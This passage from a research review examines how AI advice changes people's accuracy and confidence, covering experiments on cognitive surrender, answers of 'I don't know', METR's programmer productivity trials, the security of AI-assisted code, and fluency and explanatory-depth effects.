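The researchers also measured need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and used a two-minute reasoning test to measure fluid intelligence. People who scored higher on either were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But need for cognition mainly affected whether people consulted the chatbot and had no clear effect on whether they then followed it. In the second experiment, neither trait clearly predicted following the chatbot, while trust still did. Both traits appeared protective when the researchers pooled all three experiments. Some of that protection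 may just be skill at puzzles, since people who reason well get more of them right with or without a chatbot.

Participants rated their trust in AI after finishing the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have increased the trust they reported, rather than trust leading them to follow it. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attitudes to AI a week before the task, and still found that people who were favourable to AI accepted more of its errors, while sceptics caught more. Trust therefore probably makes people more vulnerable to bad advice, though none of these studies manipulated trust experimentally.

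### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, mainly to study whether people would decline to answer. Shaw and Nave didn't study this.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. In the first experiment, participants could question the chatbot live. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in the later experiments participants saw one of three answers the researchers had saved for each question.

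| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live chatbot) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (saved answers) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
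| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost never answered "I don't know". This was not necessarily a mistake when wrong answers had no penalty, because even a doubtful suggestion was better than no answer.

In Experiment 2 without stakes, the share of wrong answers rose by about 33 percentage points with AI. About 16 of those points came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and about 18 from people who would otherwise have answered correctly. The loss of right answers is more troubling because it means the AI led people to give up answers they knew or could have guessed.

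Without AI, people were well calibrated on average, at 29.6% confident and 28% correct. With AI, their confidence rose to 75.9% and their accuracy fell to 10%. Some of the rise in confidence must come from people no longer answering "I don't know", since those answers presumably got low ratings. But even if everyone who said "I don't know" had rated their confidence at zero, this would explain only about 5 of the 46 points.

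The rise was also far larger than in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Few people know what colour a cartoon turtle is, so their confidence had much further to rise, and most could not check the answer without searching elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in Experiment 2, because they suspected that asking about it made people guess more.

When no money was at stake, participants with AI got between 7% and 11% right, about what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Copying everything would have scored between 6% and 11%, because one of the 18 saved AI answers, that the turtle is green, counts as right under the researchers' marking scheme, and another, that the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white with blue trim, arguably does too.

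### What money at stake changed

In half of the conditions in Experiments 2 to 4, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Under these rules, answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

People with AI answered far too often. Based on the averages in Experiment 3, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, while someone without it would lose about 3 cents.

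In Experiment 3, putting money at stake still reduced how often people asked for AI advice, from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5, and raised the share of right answers with AI from 11% to 16%. People got no feedback on their answers, so money alone can make people somewhat more careful with AI, although it didn't in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In Experiment 3, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it, a similar rise in percentage points. The researchers conclude that AI and stakes acted largely independently. In relative terms, however, stakes had a much larger effect on people with AI, whose rate roughly quadrupled.

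In Experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. The results were nearly the same as when people had to ask for it, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI, though most did when they had the choice, on about five questions out of six.

### What rigged advice can and can't show

When an AI is usually right, people who follow it do better, so it is hard to tell sensible trust from carelessness. Researchers can separate the two by controlling whether the advice is right. Shaw and Nave's experiments did this at random, so the chatbot's answers must have caused the difference in people's accuracy between when it was right and when it was wrong.

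These experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to give wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about which car a character drives, but were often right on the other five.

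The error rate decides whether AI looks harmful. Suppose that people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had behaved in the same way, and had been just as confident, with a chatbot that was right more often:

| How often the chatbot is right | Right answers | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% | 65 | 20 points |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 51% | 77 | 26 points |
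| 68% | 58% | 77 | 19 points |
| 95% | 69% | 77 | 8 points |

On these assumptions, the chatbot improves accuracy when it is right more than about 36% of the time, and reduces overconfidence when it is right more than about two-thirds of the time. The 68% in the table is GPT-4o's score on the law school problems that Fernandes and colleagues used. Their participants were also no more overconfident with ChatGPT than without it, so the two sets of experiments conflict less than they first seem to.

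The table is too simple because real mistakes aren't random. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time may make most of its errors on obscure or difficult questions, which people are least able to check. People may also check less as they get used to a reliable chatbot. The average user would then be less overconfident than without AI, but no better at noticing the remaining errors, and perhaps worse.

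News coverage can miss this distinction. Constantin's (2026) headline in The Next Web, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, leaves out that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. The headline describes what happens when people follow bad advice, but reads as though AI advice were generally bad.

### Is "cognitive surrender" more than automation bias?

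Shaw and Nave present their results as evidence for a new theory of thinking. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. In their theory, people still use System 2 during cognitive offloading but bypass it during cognitive surrender. They think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a better system can be the right choice.

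The theory depends on how people think, but the experiments mainly recorded their answers. When participants consulted a chatbot that was wrong, Shaw and Nave classed the result as surrender if the participant gave the chatbot's answer (73% of cases) and as offloading if the participant rejected it and solved the puzzle (20%). In the remaining 7%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. By this measure, someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then asked the chatbot to confirm it would count as surrendering. So would someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

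The older idea of automation bias already covers following a machine's wrong advice. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas cognitive surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI. Shimabukuro (2026), in a critique written with Claude's help, objects that they never show that their theory makes different predictions. That criticism seems right about these three experiments, because research on automation bias also gives reason to expect people to follow wrong advice, especially if they trust the machine. Even Marcoccia and colleagues, who adopt the term "cognitive surrender", link the effect of stakes to older findings that people rely less on automation when they are accountable for accuracy.

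Shaw and Nave proposed a test that might separate surrender from an ordinary rule of thumb such as "the chatbot is usually right". They wrote that if people follow the AI mainly because they think it is accurate, feedback showing its mistakes should make them follow it less. In the third experiment, rewards and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the AI's wrong answers. People still followed most of the wrong advice, but they had only seven puzzles in which to unlearn any trust they already had. The result fits a rule of thumb at least as well as it fits surrender.

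*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also uses this distinction to explain why students retained less mathematics after using generative AI, when calculators and spreadsheets had not caused a similar decline. The explanation is plausible, but a drop in learning doesn't by itself show that students stopped scrutinising the answers.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that Shaw and Nave consider System 3 as influential in decisions today as intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave's experiments can't establish that, because they relied on seven puzzles of one unusual type, designed to have a tempting wrong answer. To show that cognitive surrender differs from automation bias, and to measure how common it is, researchers would need to observe whether people check the answers they accept, including the right ones.

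## Do people overrate the speed and quality of AI-assisted work?

Experienced programmers in a 2025 trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Newer tools probably do save programmers time, but people still seem to overestimate how much. The evidence on quality is thinner. Most programmers who write insecure code think it is secure, whether or not they used AI.

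A market report or a new piece of software has no single correct version to check it against. To find out whether people misjudge the speed or quality of such work, researchers have to time it or have experts examine it, then compare the results with what the workers believed.

### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The programmers chose the tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average.

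For each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When they could use it, the programmers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They logged how long each task took, including any fixes a reviewer asked for.

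| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

On these averages, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the programmers would think it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been slight. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed AI had given them.

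The programmers would have found it hard to notice the slowdown, even though the measured times came from their own logs. Each of them did about 15 tasks of very different lengths, and did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody could compare the same task done both ways.

They misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they could tell roughly which tasks would be long and which would be short. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they used AI.

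Screen recordings suggest why the work may have felt quicker. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They also spent more time with nothing happening on screen. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have assumed it was also faster.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might gain a lot from the same tools.

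### The follow-up with newer tools

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task by themselves. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

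Even these figures are unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

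The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than it measured. Agents also made time harder to record, because people worked on something else while the agent ran. METR is redesigning the study and might pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, set the tasks itself, or have each programmer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

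So the 2025 finding that people felt faster while they were slower probably no longer holds for most programmers. It is less clear whether they still overestimate the gain. Some participants in the second experiment reported very large speed-ups, but METR gives no average to compare with the measured times.

### What people say in surveys

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would mean tasks took 67% less time. This is well above the 38% reduction at the optimistic end of METR's experimental measurements. But the survey respondents were different people doing different work, and the experiment was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

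Working three times as fast also doesn't necessarily make people's work three times as valuable. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI she wouldn't have built it, because it wasn't worth a week of her time. METR therefore also asked how much more valuable people's work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

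Even those figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, but they may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to respond.

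But some of the gains are probably real and growing. The research group Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days included work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

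The same difference between felt and measured gains appears across other research on programming. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 papers, found that people's opinions of AI coding assistants were largely positive, while objective measurements more often showed no effect or a negative one. The two kinds of study often measured different things, so this doesn't prove that the people with positive opinions were wrong. Some questionnaires also didn't let people distinguish no effect from a negative one. A programmer who disagrees that "my productivity is improved" might mean that AI made no difference or that it made things worse.

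High satisfaction with an AI tool doesn't mean that users think it saves them a lot of time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. While 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Satisfaction and perceived savings were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.34), and nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes a week.

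### Simple tasks that take longer with AI

Using AI can also waste time on tasks that hardly need it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies with a total of 2,691 US participants. The tasks all took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and summarising a short article. Each task had an easy and a harder version.

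In the first study, 498 people could use GPT-4o on any of their four tasks, and did so on 47% of them. A separate group read the tasks and said they would prefer to use AI on 33%. For the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but they asked the second group what they would prefer to do, not what they expected to do. The first group also had a chatbot right below the answer box, and the researchers counted even a single question asked out of curiosity as using it.

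The second study is stronger. One group predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned another group to do the tasks either alone or with AI.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
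| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted their unaided time almost perfectly, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. AI saved an average of 7.5 seconds per task, too little to distinguish from zero. It made people 10 seconds slower on the easy versions. If people did about equal numbers of easy and harder tasks, AI would have saved them around 25 seconds on the harder ones.

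Most of the lost time went into communicating with the chatbot. People spent 49 seconds on the prompt and 38 on the response, even though they copied 41% of the prompts from the instructions. They may have considered how fast the AI would answer but overlooked the time needed to write a prompt. They didn't make the same mistake about human help, expecting a highly intelligent partner to save them only about 11 seconds.

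The study exaggerates the problem in one way, because everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot, even to name a single Olympic medallist. It also leaves out some benefits of AI. AI did save people some effort, though less than they expected, and the researchers rejected 2.3% of the answers in the AI group as wrong or careless, compared with 4.7% in the other group. Someone who finds writing tiring might reasonably use AI for a thank-you note even if it takes as long.

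In the third study, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, did two alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. People who had just used AI chose it again 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone were no less likely to choose AI than those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference came from having used AI. The people who had used AI also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues see a possible feedback loop, but they measured the choice only minutes later, and people may have carried on with what they were already doing.

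### Insecure code that its authors think is secure

The best-known study of quality, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), tested programmers with a much older AI. It gave 33 people access to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, while another 14 worked without AI. Most were students. The researchers checked their answers for security flaws.

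| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Keep users out of files in other folders | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The people with AI did worse than the other group on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. Within the AI group, people with insecure answers trusted the AI more. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. Distrust may have made people check the code, or better programmers may have written safer code and also expected less from the AI.

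These contrasts are based on very few people. Only four people with AI solved the file task securely, and only one did so for the signing task. When the researchers combined the tasks and accounted for participants' training and experience, the effect of AI on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers with a newer tool, GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o. The two tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to let an application count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without it.

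Copilot greatly helped people get the code to work. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the code the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

Few developers realised this, although they knew that the researchers would check for security. When asked whether they had solved the task securely, 3 of the 44 disagreed after using Copilot and 8 disagreed after working without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard was also strict. Everyone left out certain protections, such as checking that the server's name matches its security certificate. A developer who has never heard of such a check won't notice when it is missing from their own code or Copilot's.

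In both this study and Perry and colleagues' experiment, people overrated the security of code they wrote with AI, but the results differ on whether AI makes the error worse. The newer study's results resemble those of the research on logic tests, in which people overestimated their scores by about as much without ChatGPT as with it.

### A flaw that none of the authors noticed

Today's agents can produce an entire analysis, which gives their users more to check. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and had 30 minutes for a task the company had used to hire data scientists.

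Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data didn't record who had left. They had to construct a stand-in for leaving from the other information, and the agent tended to do this badly. It would define "likely to leave" by certain measurements and then predict it from the same measurements, like predicting who is tall from a list of heights. The model then appeared more than 90% accurate, although it had learned nothing about who leaves.

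Fifteen participants produced a working model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it, even though four had substantial experience in data science. Some participants had asked the agent to check its own work, but it didn't find the flaw either.

Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and thought they had been more successful (0.45). But graders from the research team rated their work no more complete or valid. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the agent made people more confident than they would have been without it.

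The participants also examined an analysis without AI's help, and they missed similar problems. The analysis reported correlations close to zero but discussed what a negative correlation would mean, and none of the 20 pointed this out. They were much better at spotting mistakes visible in the text itself. People seem to be generally poor at checking claims against evidence, and an agent gives them many more claims to check.

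Few studies have asked people to rate their own AI-assisted writing or analysis and then compared those ratings with ratings from experts who didn't know whether AI had helped. Without that comparison and a control group that doesn't use AI, it is hard to say how much people overrate the quality of ordinary office work done with AI.

### Why mistakes at work surface late

Rewards and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject the chatbot's mistakes, but office workers seldom get immediate feedback. Insecure code runs normally until someone attacks it. A flawed model for predicting who will leave looks accurate until a manager compares its predictions with the people who left. By then the person who did the work may be working on something else, and a colleague or customer often finds the fault. If a colleague fixes it without telling them, they will go on believing that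 the work was quick and good.

People's sense of how fast they work with AI also leaves out other people's time. The programmers in METR's study logged the hours they spent on fixes after a review, but not the hours reviewers spent finding the problems.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) shows that developers may get little feedback. Most of the people interviewed distrusted AI-written code, and about half expected it to introduce security problems, yet they rarely reported running into any. Perhaps their code was safe because they were careful, but given Mousavi and colleagues' results, it seems at least as likely that some problems went unnoticed.

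Company data suggest that work may be piling up at later stages of software projects. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports an analysis by CircleCI of 28 million automated runs for building and testing software. Runs rose by 59%, but the median team got 7% fewer changes into the main version of its software, and the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. CircleCI sells tools for this stage of the work, so it has a commercial interest in describing it as a bottleneck. The data also don't show whether AI caused the failures or what the developers thought of the code.

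Surveys about "workslop", a term for AI-generated work that looks complete but is low quality, have a similar limitation. They record how often people think they receive it, but a recipient may be wrong about whether AI produced a bad document, and usually doesn't know how good its author thought it was.

### When workers are right about AI

Some workers' good opinion of AI matches the results. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 medical research coordinators extracted information from clinical trial plans, both with AI and by hand. They were faster with AI, and their accuracy scores were about half a standard deviation higher. Most of the 12 who answered a survey afterwards found the AI helpful and preferred it to working by hand.

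Other people can also judge AI-assisted work to be as good as unassisted work. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI helped write feedback for university students. The students received more feedback, in longer comments, and those who rated it found it as useful as feedback written without AI. Experts saw no drop in quality. In interviews, students generally said they couldn't tell which feedback AI had helped write.

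However, anyone who thinks well of AI will be right whenever it helps. The coordinators may have noticed the improvement or may have liked the tool for other reasons. A better test is whether people can distinguish tasks where AI saves a lot of time from tasks where it saves little.

METR's second experiment allows a rough version of that test, because the programmers made a forecast for every task. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI sped up the work by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. The programmers had some idea of where AI would help, though the gain on those tasks was modest. The real difference may be larger, since many kept their most promising tasks out of the experiment.

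## Why does an answer that took no effort raise confidence?

People judge an answer partly by how hard it was to reach. When they get one from a chatbot, they skip the difficulty, hesitation and mistakes that would have made them less sure of it, and the smooth, detailed prose makes it seem likely to be right. The evidence from experiments with AI is strongest for the effect of the prose. Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

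Psychologists have also suggested that people mistake outside knowledge for their own, that they feel they understand things they have only read, and that chatbots make them more confident by agreeing with them. The evidence for these ideas is more mixed, and some of it predates chatbots.

There is also less unearned confidence to explain than one might think. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, ChatGPT users were more confident in their wrong answers than unaided people were, but they did not overestimate their scores any more than unaided people did.

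### What disappears when the answer comes at once

Suppose the analyst has to estimate the size of the electric bicycle market. Working alone, she searches her memory, finds little and realizes that she doesn't know the subject well. She tries two methods, gets different figures and hesitates between them. Halfway through a paragraph, she notices that her conclusion doesn't follow and rewrites it. By the end, she has an estimate and a fair idea of which parts of it are shaky.

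Someone who asks a chatbot gets a finished paragraph in seconds. The model may have given several figures nearly equal probability, but the paragraph contains only one. They can still doubt that figure, but they have to look for reasons to, whereas they would have come across some if they had done the work themselves.

People do use difficulty to judge their own abilities. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, taking a hard quiz led people to lower their ratings of their own knowledge, memory and intelligence. This happened whether or not the researchers told them (falsely) that about half the population knew the answers. Finding the questions hard and then seeing the right answers seems to have been enough to lower their ratings.

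Thinking of alternatives also lowers confidence. In older experiments, people who came up with their own answer to an open question were less confident in it than people who were shown the same answer, probably because they had considered other possibilities. After a short distracting task, the two groups were equally confident. When everyone could see the full list of options, people who had chosen the answer were more confident than those who were shown it. This suggests that a chatbot's answer is most likely to seem too certain on open-ended work, where the user never sees the alternatives.

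But these warning signs are only moderately useful. People who worked through the logic problems without ChatGPT faced every difficulty themselves and still overestimated their scores.

### Smooth and detailed answers

Statements that are easy to take in, which psychologists call "fluent", tend to seem truer and more familiar. Jordan (2022), in *Semantic Context Produces Overconfidence in One's Ability to Perform Highly Specialised Skills*, cites research suggesting that a fluent experience can quickly make people overconfident. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies the idea to AI tutors, arguing that students reward immediate answers and smooth conversation even though these spare them the struggle that would help them learn. But its evidence on fluency comes from older laboratory studies that didn't involve AI.

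*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to AI-written explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Some groups got multiple-choice exam questions that most people find very hard, and others got trivia questions.

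The researchers also measured the AI's own confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

| AI and type of question | AUC of the AI's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence in the AI |
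|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities indicated fairly well which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of this. People who read the explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the AI was right more often than it was. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. With GPT-3.5, people's confidence differed from the AI's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

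In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the AI was. The longer the text, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But the average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest versions, so the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

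People were also much less confident when the AI wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's calibration and AUC both improved. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because people can know that the AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

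The participants were judging the AI's answers, not their own work. But on the multiple-choice questions they also gave their own answers, and they adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time. When most of a person's answers come from the AI, overconfidence in the AI easily becomes overconfidence in the joint result.

The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People may have overestimated the AI partly because they expected ordinary questions. The models are also old. The experiment didn't isolate fluency, because long explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, and it is usually sensible to believe a claim more when it comes with reasons. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to present the same reasons in smooth and in clumsy prose. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people's confidence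 rose only once they saw an explanation or a heatmap, which also suggests that explanations matter more than answers.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why AI explanations sound more confident than the model's own probabilities warrant. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever explanation best fits that answer and leave out the alternatives it nearly chose.

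An AI's stated confidence may also affect how confident people are in themselves. Koch describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not remove it.

### Mistaking outside knowledge for one's own

Looking things up can make people feel more knowledgeable than they are. Fisher, Goddu and Keil tested this in nine experiments, reported in 2015. In the basic version, some people searched online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others answered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to new questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although nothing they had found would help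 with the new questions.

Fisher suggests in NPR's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015) that the lack of effort is part of the cause. Someone who asks a friend has to admit that they don't know, but with a search engine "we are not forced to face our own ignorance".

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages didn't account for the difference. In the last experiment, some people did no searching but saw a list of results with short previews before reading the explanations. They were as confident as those who had searched.

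This suggests that familiarity is the cause. When people glimpse a text beforehand, it feels familiar once they read it properly, and they mistake that familiarity for knowledge. If this is right, the finding may not fully apply to chatbots, which often give an answer without a list of previews.

*Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on general knowledge, memory for events, and problem solving. People judged themselves more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose to get it. Chatbots usually respond quickly, which should make people's self-judgements less accurate, but people generally have to ask them, which should help. AI summaries that appear unasked above search results involve neither a delay nor an active choice.

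Most of these experiments only compare self-ratings between groups, which can't show which group is wrong. In *The Impact of Assistance Types on The Overconfidence of Help-Seekers*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested people afterwards. They gave 126 Chinese students ten general knowledge questions. Some could search with Baidu, some could ask the experimenter for answers, and some had no help. The students then predicted how many of ten similar questions they could answer alone, and tried to answer them. Those who had used Baidu overestimated themselves more than either other group.

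In a second study with 192 students, Bi and colleagues asked some of them to keep thinking about the question while they sought help. This reduced overconfidence among those who searched online, but not among those who asked a person. The researchers conclude that people who search online think less about the question, and that this is an important reason they overrate themselves.

The search effect doesn't always appear. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, lists six papers that found it and one that didn't. It also points out that the mistake may do little harm if people can use the same source when they need it. A doctor who can always consult a reference database at work doesn't need to know exactly which facts she has memorized. *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis of studies up to June 2023, links frequent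 internet searching to changes in how people judge their own minds, but the results differed by region.

It isn't clear whether a chatbot affects people's confidence the way a search engine does or the way the experimenter who supplied answers did. It is as quick as a search engine, but its conversational replies make it plain that someone or something else did the work. The results so far don't suggest much confusion about whose knowledge it is. Fernandes and colleagues' participants expected to do much worse without ChatGPT, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that access to AI barely changed the test scores students predicted. The idea that people mistake a chatbot's knowledge for their own is plausible, but most of the support for it comes from studies of search engines.

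### Feeling that one understands

People think they understand how everyday things work until they have to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, write out step by step how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell. The effort of explaining had revealed gaps people hadn't noticed.

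People who have a chatbot write an explanation for them may never notice the gaps in their own understanding. Watching someone else perform a skill has a similar effect. According to Chicago Booth's *Easier seen than done*, Kardas and O'Brien found that the more often people watched a performance, the better they thought they could perform the skill, but their ability didn't improve.

There is some evidence of the illusion with AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of how an AI system makes its decisions. They felt they understood the system, but were poor at predicting what it would decide in new cases. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts about AI systems' decisions, with and without explanations written by a language model. With the explanations, most people felt they understood the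 charts better and trusted them more. The gain was about the same for people with and without a master's degree. We can't tell from these ratings whether people actually understood more, because a good explanation should also make people feel they understand better.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared people's confidence with their actual competence. In the study, 85 students and recent graduates each used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. The four included an ordinary chatbot and one that made users explain things themselves.

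| Learning a concept | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Graded understanding (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.65 | 1.90 |
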